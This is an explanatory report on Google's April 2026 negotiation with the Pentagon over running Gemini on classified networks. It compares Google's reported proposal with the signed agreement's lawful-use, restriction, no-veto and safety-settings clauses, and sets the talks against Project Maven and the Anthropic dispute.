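# Google's negotiating position in the April 2026 Pentagon talks on classified use of Gemini

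## How Google came to negotiate classified work with the Pentagon

In April 2026, Google negotiated the terms on which the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) could run Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, on classified networks. The two sides signed an agreement on April 27. It included limits Google had proposed on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but legal experts say the wording creates no enforceable duty for the Pentagon.

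The full text of the April agreement has not become public, so accounts of it depend on reporting. The Information, a technology news site, broke the story of the signing on April 28, citing one person familiar with the matter. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relays the central term, that the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) quotes parts of the restriction clause, which covers domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the clause, Google's technology is "not intended for" these uses and "should not be used for" them, and the sentence ends with the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control". In a more general statement, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal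 with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it supports government agencies "across both classified and non-classified projects".

### Classified networks

A classified network is a government computer network, closed to the public internet, for information that the government believes would harm national security if it leaked. The US military uses such networks for a wide range of work, including mission planning and weapons targeting, as Reuters noted in its story on the deal. A model with access only to unclassified systems can draft a memo or summarise a regulation, but on a classified network it can also be used for the work that the restriction clause is about.

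A company cannot simply extend an existing service to these networks. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes the Pentagon's cloud security rules, sorts data into "Impact Levels" in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Level 5 covers the most sensitive unclassified material, Level 6 covers classified material up to Secret, and separate policies cover anything above Secret. DISA approves individual cloud services rather than whole companies. Software that runs on another provider's approved cloud must still pass its own assessment, because it has to meet many of the same security controls as the underlying machines.

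Level 6 also requires the provider to dedicate the entire infrastructure to government use and keep it separate from everything else the provider runs. Users connect through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret-level network, or through other approved circuits. DISA expects the service to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial one, and only a provider under contract to a federal agency may supply it. Classified use of Gemini therefore required a second installation on separate machines, a security approval for that installation, and a contract that covered it.

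Google had much of the infrastructure for classified work before anyone negotiated terms of use. In April 2025 it announced that customers could run Gemini on their own premises through Google Distributed Cloud, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Google Expands AI Use for Productivity, Cybersecurity in Government at Next 25*. Three months later, Kelly (2025) wrote in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* that this product and its "air-gapped" appliance, which works without connecting to outside networks, had gained Level 6 authorisation. Google Distributed Cloud already had Top Secret authorisation. Those approvals covered the cloud, and under DISA's rule they would not have extended to Gemini automatically.

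### From Project Maven to the 2025 principles

Google had already been through one public fight over military AI. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage, and Google supplied image-recognition technology for it. Nolan describes that analysis as part of the military's targeting workflows. Thousands of employees signed an open letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) quotes a sentence from the letter: "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Several people resigned. Google's management resisted at first, then chose not to renew the contract.

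In June 2018, days after confirming that decision, Google published a set of AI principles, AP reported at the time. Most were aims to weigh against one another, but the last part listed four areas in which Google would "not design or deploy AI". These were technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury; surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"; and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

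The exclusions were narrower than their later reputation suggests. Google wrote in the same post that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The weapons exclusion depended on a technology's "principal purpose or implementation", which is hard to apply to a general-purpose model that can both write emails and sort intelligence. The exclusions were also company policy, so they did not bind customers and Google could withdraw them.

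Google withdrew the four exclusions on February 4, 2025. Tiku and De Vynck found them still on the principles page in an archived copy from January 30. In Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the change, Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis and senior vice president James Manyika argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology in very wide use and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should together build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Google replaced the old structure with three broad tenets and a balancing test, under which it would assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh" its risks. It would also consider whether a project needed custom development or relied on general-purpose technology that was already widely available.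 The 2018 principles had included a similar factor, but alongside a list of things Google would not do at all.

SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes Google's new commitment to "appropriate human oversight", and the restriction clause in the April agreement has similar wording, "appropriate human oversight and control". Google may have brought its own wording to the talks, but the phrase is common enough in writing about military AI that the overlap could be chance.

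The blog post also cited Google's terms of use, which still prohibited "illegal use of our services". That prohibition adds no restriction for a customer whose contract already permits only lawful uses. With the old exclusions gone, any firm limit on the Pentagon's lawful uses would have to come from the contract.

### The July 2025 contract

The contract dates from July 14, 2025, five months after Google revised its principles. That day, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. CDAO said the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks instead of answering one question at a time, in areas including warfighting and intelligence.

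The $200 million was a ceiling on the Pentagon's spending. According to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to Google at the time of the award, one per cent of that ceiling, and the same sum to Anthropic. The notice gives July 2026 as the estimated completion date, but the federal record in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013* shows a term ending July 14, 2027. One date may mark the end of the work and the other the end of the agreement itself. When Google negotiated in April 2026, it therefore had either under three months or more than a year of the original project left, depending on which date applies.

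The award is an other transaction agreement. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), from the audit office of the US Congress, defines this as a flexible contracting mechanism outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The Pentagon may use the form to attract companies that would otherwise avoid defence work. DAU's *Other Transactions*, from the Pentagon's own acquisition university, classes such agreements as "legally binding instruments". Ordinary federal contracts come with many standard clauses, but in these agreements officials can include, amend or leave out terms, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains.

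In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, points out that the Contract Disputes Act, which lets ordinary contractors bring claims against the government, does not apply to other transaction agreements. The parties can write a similar procedure into the agreement, but they do not have to. She writes that, for limits on AI, "the guardrails are whatever the parties negotiate". If Google and the Pentagon left out a definition or a remedy, no standard clause supplies one.

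According to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026), Google granted classified access in April through an amendment to this $200 million contract. If so, the April agreement has the same legal form as the contract. Outsiders have not seen most of the provisions that determine how much protection the combined document gives either side.

### Gemini on unclassified systems

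Gemini reached ordinary Pentagon staff before it reached classified networks. On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an in-house platform for commercial AI models, with Gemini for Government as its first offering. Google Cloud (2025) said the intended audience was 3 million civilian and military personnel. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's launch message described tasks such as writing documents and doing research.

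All of this work was unclassified. The Department of War wrote in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) that every tool on the platform was certified for Impact Level 5. It also advertised a feature that checks Gemini's output against Google Search, which could not work the same way on a system cut off from the internet.

*ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) describes how OpenAI's and xAI's models joined Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal, and quotes Hegseth telling staff that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". Google's position on the portal was still solid. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced two newer Gemini models for it on April 27, 2026, the day Google signed the April agreement.

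### The January 2026 strategy memo

In a strategy memo issued on January 9, 2026, a month after GenAI.mil launched, Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services (Department of War, 2026). The April talks fell within that period, which ended on July 8.

Hegseth's second instruction was that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is the vendor's list of what customers may not do with its product. Tillipman reads the instruction as aimed at technical restrictions, including filters and a model's trained refusals, as well as contractual ones. That seems the natural reading, since a contract permitting every lawful use would be of little use to a commander if the model refused the request.

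In the memo, Hegseth also said he wanted GenAI.mil to put leading models in the hands of personnel "at all classification levels", which made expanding Gemini from unclassified to classified use an official goal. He told CDAO to arrange for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. To meet that demand, a vendor has to keep supplying updates, including on classified networks. Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend.

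The memo contains no text for the standard clause, does not define lawful use, and names nobody outside the Pentagon to judge whether a use is lawful. The memo's wording also leaves it unclear whether the 180-day order applied to existing contracts, though the Pentagon did press the demand on companies that held them. Tillipman concludes that the order in effect requires removing any vendor restriction that goes further than the law does. If she is right, Google could not have kept a binding ban on a lawful use without an exception to the policy. A sentence about Gemini's intended use would not conflict with the policy, provided that it forbade nothing.

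Tillipman notes that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had proposed a similar clause for its AI contracts. Under the draft, AI systems could not refuse to produce outputs or analyses based on a vendor's discretionary policies.

### The setting of the April talks

Anthropic's Claude models were the first from a leading AI company on US classified networks. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and on February 27, 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier threatens national security. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal allowing "any lawful use", and it amended the wording days later after a public backlash. xAI also accepted lawful-use terms for classified work. Google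 therefore entered talks with two competitors already supplying models on the Pentagon's terms and a third shut out for refusing them.

Talks were under way by March 10, eleven days after the designation. In Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that Gemini agents would start on unclassified networks because most users were there, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret". He said discussions with Google about the classified step were taking place. The Information reported Google's requests on April 16.

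## What Google sought and proposed before signing

### The April 16 report

Most of what outsiders know about Google's requests comes from an article by Erin Woo in The Information on April 16, 2026, eleven days before the signing. Two people with direct knowledge of the discussions told Woo that Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon run Gemini in classified settings. Only one of them described the terms. That person said the agreement under discussion would permit all lawful uses, and that Google had proposed additional contract language to keep the Pentagon from using Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons (including targeting) that lacked "appropriate" human oversight and control.

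Two sources reported the talks, but only one reported the terms. Reuters' *Google, Pentagon discuss classified AI deal, the Information reports* (2026) relayed The Information's article the same day, and neither the Pentagon nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, immediately responded to Reuters' questions. The signed agreement supports the single-source account of the terms. Its restriction clause, as Nolan quoted it, covers the same two subjects and uses nearly the same phrase about human oversight.

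Woo paraphrased Google's proposal, quoting only the word "appropriate", so the article shows which subjects Google raised but not how firm a commitment it asked for. Google may have written that the Pentagon "shall not" use Gemini for these purposes, which would be a ban, or it may equally have written the softer "should not" that appears in the signed clause.

Other outlets changed the proposal when they reported it. Reuters left out targeting. Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* says Google asked for limits on "fully autonomous weapons", a narrower category than Woo's. Keegan's *Google ditches its objection to defense work, pitches Gemini to Pentagon* left out the condition about human oversight, so Google seemed to want autonomous weapons ruled out altogether. Woo's version is the most reliable. Its mention of targeting matters because it suggests that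 Google had in mind software that helps choose what to strike as well as the weapon that does the striking.

Keegan and Tom's Hardware both wrote that Google was seeking a deal similar to the one OpenAI already had with the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI vendor. DIGITIMES Asia's *Google reportedly in talks with Pentagon over classified use of Gemini* relayed that the two sides had made progress, but noted that Google's terms might not be in the final agreement.

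After the signing, however, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) called Google's contract more permissive than OpenAI's, because OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google agreed to adjust its own on request. The draft may have changed in those eleven days, or it may have resembled OpenAI's contract only in the two restrictions and differed on safety settings all along.

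Drafts of the Google agreement would settle what Google proposed, but none has been made public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept, a news site, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The records, many heavily redacted, cover the July 2025 contracts with all four companies and some later amendments. One document reflects OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. As of September 8, 2026, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

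### What Google accepted and what it asked for

The Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses. In February, administration officials insisted that Google and OpenAI would both have to accept this demand before moving onto classified networks, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). By April, Google was negotiating on that basis.

Google had accepted the phrase once before. DIGITIMES Asia, again relaying The Information, reported that a November 2025 agreement let the military use Google's models for all lawful purposes on unclassified systems. Gemini launched on GenAI.mil shortly afterward. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI had also lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military use.

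A source told Axios that the requirement Google had accepted was hardly relevant on unclassified systems, where staff would be using the models to make PowerPoint slides and were "not going to be developing autonomous weapons". On a classified network, the same permission can cover intelligence analysis, mission planning and targeting. Google was therefore giving the Pentagon much more in April than in November, even though the wording had barely changed.

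Google accepted the lawful-use standard and asked in return for additional language on the two subjects on which Anthropic had refused to compromise. Anthropic had rejected the standard and insisted on blocking certain uses. The January memo left little room for the language Google requested to work as a ban.

Woo reported that Google's initial proposal would have allowed Gemini to be used in autonomous weapons and targeting as long as humans kept "appropriate" oversight and control. This restriction was weaker than Google's 2018 pledge, which had ruled out AI for weapons entirely.

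This position fits Google's reported withdrawal in February from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms. The company dropped out after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web, citing Bloomberg. Google seems to have been unwilling to build a particular weapon but willing to sell general access to a model that the military might use in many ways. It could leave the contest on its own authority, but it needed the Pentagon's agreement to set limits on general access.

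Google probably wanted limits for reasons beyond public relations. Sources told Axios in February that executives at Google and OpenAI shared some of the concerns that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised about how the military might use their models. Axios also suggested that both companies feared a staff revolt like the one over Project Maven. Google declined to comment, so it is unclear how much each concern mattered.

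### What Google stood to gain

Google had a commercial interest in government work, though the sums were small for a company of its size. Tom's Hardware relays figures from an internal strategic plan seen by The Information. Google Public Sector, the division that sells to governments, aimed for about $6 billion in bookings from 2025 through 2027, including $2 billion from defence. Bookings are the value of signed contracts, which a company may take years to collect.

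The defence target averages about $670 million a year over three years, or less than 0.2% of the more than $400 billion in revenue that Google earned in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026) described defence AI as "immaterial" to revenue on that scale. Patrick Moorhead, head of the analyst firm Moor Insights & Strategy, told Axios that Google nevertheless needed income from outside consumer advertising to balance its business.

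Google Public Sector, which ran the Pentagon talks according to Tom's Hardware, had a strong reason to want an agreement because of its defence target and its history. The target mattered more to the division than to Google as a whole, and the July 2025 contract would supply a tenth of it if the Pentagon spent all $200 million. Google set up the division in 2022 and hired former government workers, contractors and military veterans to staff it, according to DIGITIMES Asia.

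Google was also well behind its rivals in cloud computing. It held roughly 14% of the overall market at the end of 2025, against 28% for Amazon and 21% for Microsoft, according to Synergy Research Group figures cited by Tom's Hardware. The gap was wider in classified work, where both competitors ran substantial workloads and Google did not. DIGITIMES Asia cites separate data showing that Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon had won virtually all of the US government's contracts with the largest cloud companies. Google also lost a bid in 2025 for the Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme.

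Google could use Gemini to catch up, because a customer that wants the model on a classified network also needs machines there to run it. Google's cloud already had the security approvals, but it had relatively little hardware in the approved environment, according to one of The Information's sources, cited by Tom's Hardware. The talks therefore covered hardware as well as the model. In the short term, Google would add racks of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most of the industry uses for AI.

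The talks also covered tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs. Nobody had yet run them in an approved classified environment. Tom's Hardware notes that Google trains and runs Gemini mostly on TPUs in its commercial cloud. Using them for classified work would have fitted DISA's wish for classified services that closely match commercial ones. It would also have brought Google's chips into a market that its competitors dominated.

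In May, Fortune (2026) wrote that Google could defend the deal by arguing that rejecting the Pentagon's language could have brought significant legal and business risks. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the same designation against Google would have endangered the defence business that its public-sector division was trying to build, and perhaps much of its other federal work.

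### Who sought the deal

Keegan's headline describes Google as pitching Gemini to the Pentagon, and the article describes the company as "actively working" to get its model into classified settings. Woo's account more neutrally describes the two parties as negotiating an agreement, though its headline refers to Google rebuilding its military ties. The April 16 report doesn't settle whether Google sought the deal, and there is other evidence on each side.

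Google had been marketing itself for classified work since at least July 2025, when it announced its $200 million contract and Google Cloud advertised secure environments for the Pentagon's "most sensitive classified data and applications". The strongest evidence of Google's initiative is a meeting on February 26, 2026, the day before the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, met Emil Michael to present Google as a defence partner and offered a reliable and expanded supply of AI tools, according to a New York Times report summarised in Telecomlive's *As Anthropic clashed with Department of Defense, Google Cloud CEO quietly met*.

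Kurian's offer shows that a senior Google executive wanted the Pentagon's business while Anthropic's position there was collapsing. It is not evidence that Google opened the talks on classified use, since Axios had named Google as a party to those talks a week earlier and the summary does not include who asked for the meeting.

The Pentagon had been pushing in the same direction since Hegseth's January memo. Jeans and Seetharaman's Reuters story, *Exclusive-Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks, sources say* (2026), reports that Michael told technology executives at a White House event on February 10 that the military wanted AI models on both unclassified and classified networks. The Pentagon wanted them without many of the restrictions that companies normally apply. The story also quotes an official saying that the Pentagon was moving to deploy leading AI "across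 all classification levels". The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* lists Google among the companies under pressure.

The dispute with Anthropic gave the Pentagon a practical reason to hurry. Until xAI's agreement in February, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems. Axios reported on February 19 that negotiations with the other three companies had become more urgent as officials considered how to replace Claude. One official admitted that the dispute also helped the Pentagon set the tone with those companies. Four days later, Axios reported that the Pentagon was speeding up the talks and, according to a source, had contacted OpenAI to "reignite" theirs. There is no similar account of a renewed approach to Google.

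Hegseth had shown some interest in Google in particular. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that he was highlighting only Google and xAI among the four contract holders. Michael's statement on March 10 that the Pentagon would "get to" classified and top secret networks after unclassified ones is also good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the deal. But the talks had been under way for weeks by then, so the statement doesn't show how they began.

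It is unknown who made the first approach. Jeans and Seetharaman reported "ongoing negotiations" between the Pentagon and the leading AI companies on February 11, and later coverage also starts with the talks already under way. Biddle writes that the prototypes the four companies agreed to build in July 2025, for purposes including warfighting and intelligence, later formed the basis of the tools now on classified networks. There may therefore have been no separate first approach, if Google and the Pentagon treated classified access as the next stage of their existing contract.

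Google sought the deal in the sense that it wanted the work and sent a senior executive to ask for more of it. The Pentagon wanted several suppliers on its classified networks, told the industry so, and set the main condition before Google's proposed restrictions became public. The evidence therefore does not show that Google had to persuade a reluctant or indifferent Pentagon to negotiate.

### The Pentagon's doubts about Google

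The New York Times reported on March 18, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that parts of the Pentagon were still reluctant to rely on Google because of its 2018 decision to drop Project Maven. A former official with knowledge of the talks added that some in the Trump administration feared Google could agree to broad military use of its AI and then back out again.

Recent actions by Google employees had brought back memories of 2018. On March 9, Anthropic sued over its designation, and more than 30 people from Google and OpenAI signed an amicus brief, a filing in which outsiders to a lawsuit offer the court their views, in its support. Axios reported that the signatories included Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and that other employees had written to executives asking them to back Anthropic's safety goals. The former official told The New York Times that the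 brief added to the administration's concerns.

Google largely stayed out of the dispute, and some analysts thought the tactic was working. Moorhead told Axios on March 11 that OpenAI had looked opportunistic and Anthropic had been blacklisted, while "Google gained the most ground and nobody's talking about it". Pentagon officials apparently paid more attention to what Google's staff were doing. By then, the DeepMind researcher Alex Turner was campaigning internally against a deal without firm limits.

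These doubts help to explain why Kurian offered reliability as well as good models. An official who worried that Google might walk away would also have had reason to resist any proposed restriction that gave it grounds to do so. The reporting does not show whether officials made that argument in the talks, or whether Google softened its proposal to reassure them.

### From "close" to signed

By February 23, The New York Times had reported that Google was "close" to a deal on classified use and that OpenAI was "not close", according to Axios. A defence official disputed the contrast and told Axios that talks were continuing with both companies. OpenAI announced its agreement first, four days later, and Google signed two months after that.

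On February 24, a senior Pentagon official said that the AI companies other than Anthropic and xAI were "close" to being ready for use in classified settings (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This use of "close" differs from the earlier one because readiness depends partly on hardware and security approvals, and a company can be ready without having settled a contract.

Nobody involved has explained publicly why Google took much longer than OpenAI. The shortage of approved hardware, officials' doubts and disagreement over the restrictions could each have slowed the talks. The Pentagon also had less need to rush once OpenAI and xAI had agreed to supply models.

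| Date (2026) | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 | Michael tells technology executives that the Pentagon wants their models on classified networks | Reuters |
| February 19 | Google, OpenAI and xAI are negotiating terms; officials want "all lawful use" | Axios |
| February 23 | A defence official disputes a report that Google is much closer to a deal than OpenAI | Axios |
| February 26 | Kurian meets Michael and offers an expanded supply of AI tools | Telecomlive, from The New York Times |
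| February 27 | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk; OpenAI announces its own deal | Widely reported |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues; Google employees support it in an amicus brief | Axios |
| March 10 | Michael says classified and top secret use will follow unclassified use | Bloomberg |
| March 18 | Report that some officials doubt Google's reliability | The New York Times |
| April 16 | Report that Google would permit all lawful uses and has proposed two restrictions | The Information |
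| April 27, 4 p.m. | Google and the Pentagon sign | Bloomberg |

Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) attributes the time of signing to a person familiar with the matter and doesn't give a time zone. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter the same day urging Sundar Pichai to refuse a classified deal. On April 28 a Google spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the agreement was an amendment to the company's existing contract.

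## What the signed agreement kept, omitted and added

On April 28, the day after the signing, The Information quoted several terms of the agreement. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post repeats the wording at length. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Its restriction clause covers two uses of the "AI System": domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, with "(including target selection)" after the second. The system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" these purposes, and the sentence ends with the qualifier "without appropriate human oversight and control".

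Two other terms favour the Pentagon. One gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". The other, which Reuters only paraphrased, requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The table compares these terms with the proposal Woo described on April 16 and with the statement Google gave reporters after the signing.

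| Term | Proposal, as of April 16 | Signed terms, as of April 28 | Google's public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | All lawful uses | "any lawful government purpose" | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Domestic mass surveillance | "domestic mass surveillance" | "domestic mass surveillance" |
| Weapons | Autonomous weapons | "autonomous weapons" | "autonomous weaponry" |
| Target selection | "including targeting" | "including target selection" | Not mentioned |
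| Human oversight and control | "appropriate" human oversight and control | "appropriate human oversight and control" | "appropriate human oversight" |
| Verb used | Unknown; Woo wrote "to prevent" | "is not intended for, and should not be used for" | "should not be used for" |
| Veto | None reported | Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions | Not mentioned |
| Safety settings | None reported | Google helps adjust them at the government's request | Not mentioned |

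### What survived from the proposal

Google had asked for language on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the signed agreement's restriction clause names both in nearly the same terms. The agreement also kept the word "appropriate", attached to the same phrase about human oversight and control.

The Pentagon had little reason to object to the word "appropriate", because it already applies that qualifier to itself and interprets it for itself. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

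One phrase may have become narrower. Woo wrote "targeting", and the signed clause has "target selection". Targeting usually means a longer process, which can include finding a target, choosing a weapon and assessing the damage afterward. If Google's draft used the broader word, the final text covers less of that process. But Woo was paraphrasing and may have shortened "target selection".

The permission also changed slightly, from "all lawful uses" to "any lawful government purpose". The word "government" might limit the permission to official business or extend it to agencies outside the Pentagon. The exact wording is uncertain, since Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* and GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* both have "governmental" instead.

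The agreement capitalizes "AI System", which suggests that it defines the term. Nobody has reported the definition, so it is unclear whether the restriction clause covers only the Gemini models Google first installs or also later models and the agents the Pentagon builds with them.

### The missing verb

Woo's paraphrase left out the verb that Google proposed, and neither Reuters nor the other outlets that relayed the paraphrase reported it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Google asked for a firm ban and failed to get it, or offered "should not" from the start.

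There is a little evidence, none of it strong, that Google wanted more than it got. The Information described the proposed language as meant "to prevent" the two uses, which sounds like a ban. A DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google wouldn't cave to the Pentagon's demands. Hegseth's January policy against vendor restrictions would also explain how a ban could have been softened before the signing. But "to prevent" describes the purpose of a clause and could fit a weak clause as well as a firm one, and the managers may not have been referring to this wording.

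There is about as little evidence that "should not be used" was Google's own phrase. The rest of the restriction clause closely matches the proposal, which would be expected if the Pentagon had accepted Google's sentence more or less whole, but also if the Pentagon's lawyers had changed only the verb. Google used the same phrase in its public statement, which might mean it was Google's own wording, but the company issued that statement after the signing and could have taken the words from the contract.

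The April 16 version may not have been Google's opening request. The two sides had been talking since at least February, and Google could have dropped a firmer clause before anyone described the proposal to Woo.

Which wording Google asked for affects how to judge its negotiating. If it asked for "shall not", the Pentagon kept the two subjects but refused that wording, the most important part of the request. If it asked for "should not", it got almost exactly what it wanted on these subjects, and the complaints about weak drafting apply to Google's own draft.

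### What the agreement added and left out

The no-veto and safety-settings clauses have no known counterpart in Google's proposal. Nobody has reported who wrote them, but the Pentagon is more likely to have done so, because both serve aims it had stated openly. The Washington Examiner noted that officials had refused throughout the dispute with Anthropic to give private companies the final say over how the military uses their products. The safety-settings clause fits Hegseth's January memo.

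These clauses may not have been late additions. Woo's source described Google's requests, and the Pentagon's own terms could already have been in the draft. The two reports alone don't establish that Google accepted the clauses in the last eleven days of the talks.

The no-veto clause applies only to "lawful" decisions. On its face, it neither denies nor gives Google a right to object to unlawful ones, and no reported term specifies who decides which decisions are lawful. The safety-settings clause is harder to assess without its text. A duty to "help" could mean giving technical support when the Pentagon changes a setting, or removing any filter the Pentagon asks Google to remove.

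Google's reported restrictions also cover fewer subjects than those OpenAI describes in its own agreement. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told Biddle that the company's signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions". Neither Google's proposal nor the restriction clause has an equivalent of the third. An automated decision about whom to detain, for example, would be high-stakes but might fall outside both subjects that Google's restrictions cover.

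Biddle also found a section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February 27 amendment, and a clause that lets OpenAI engineers work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. The government redacted the entire oversight section. The April agreement could contain something similar, since The Information quoted only a few sentences of it. The reported terms don't define either restricted use or include a procedure for handling a breach, but few people have seen the full document.

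### Google's public account

Google made its case for the deal in a statement to reporters, which the Washington Examiner printed at length. It said it was proud to be part of "a broad consortium" of AI, technology and cloud companies supporting national security. Its examples of its government work were logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure.

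Google's examples may accurately describe work the company already does, but they are much milder than the uses the April agreement permits. When the Pentagon announced its classified AI agreements on May 1, it named warfighting and intelligence among the purposes of the effort.

Google then said that it remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". This resembles the restriction clause but omits two parts of it. The contract's wording is "oversight and control", but Google mentioned only oversight. A person can oversee a system by watching it, whereas control implies being able to stop or redirect it. Google also left out the contract's reference to target selection, which covers software that chooses what to attack.

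Google's spokesperson may have used the shorter version out of habit, since the company's 2025 AI principles use the phrase "appropriate human oversight". Journalists shortened the clause too. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* omits "and control" and target selection, even though it is describing the contract. Still, someone who read only Google's statement would think the contract describes a weaker human role than it does.

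In its statement, Google also described the limits as a belief, without mentioning that it had put them in a contract. It referred to "AI" in general and appealed to a consensus. It left out the no-veto clause and its duty to help adjust safety settings, the terms that would have worried its critics most.

On the day of the signing, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told staff in an internal newsletter that the company strongly supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI". The public statement also used the word "consensus", but about what AI should not do. Walker didn't mention that a deal was coming, and Transformer reports that employees learned of it from news stories shared in group chats.

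Both versions were partly true. OpenAI and xAI had accepted lawful-use terms, and Pentagon officials said they did not want to conduct mass domestic surveillance or use fully autonomous weapons. But Google's appeal to consensus left out the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over whether a supplier could hold the government to that position by contract.

Google's statement also said that it was giving the Pentagon "API access to our commercial models", some of it on Google's own infrastructure, under terms it described as standard for the industry. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests directly to a model. The phrase "commercial models" suggests that the Pentagon was getting the Gemini models that businesses use, not a version built for the military. That is compatible with the safety-settings clause, since a supplier can change the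 filters around a model without training a new one.

Google held to its position after the deal became public. According to an early May report in Fortune, the company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and plans to continue.

### How well the evidence supports the terms

The permission for lawful use is the best-supported term. An official in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the agreement contains "lawful use" language, in addition to The Information's source. A source also confirmed it to Axios, and GigaLaw summarises a news report that attributes the wording to several people with knowledge of the deal.

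The account of the other clauses comes from one anonymous person who spoke to The Information. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither Alphabet nor the Pentagon immediately responded to its questions. Many outlets reported the clauses over the following days, but those that gave a source generally cited The Information, so their articles add little independent confirmation.

There are good reasons to believe the quotations. They have the capital letters and parentheses of a legal document, which suggests that the source was working from the text rather than from memory. The restriction clause also fits the proposal that The Information had described twelve days earlier, and Google's statement closely matches the clause. The safety-settings clause is less well supported, because it is known only in paraphrase and Google's statement doesn't mention it.

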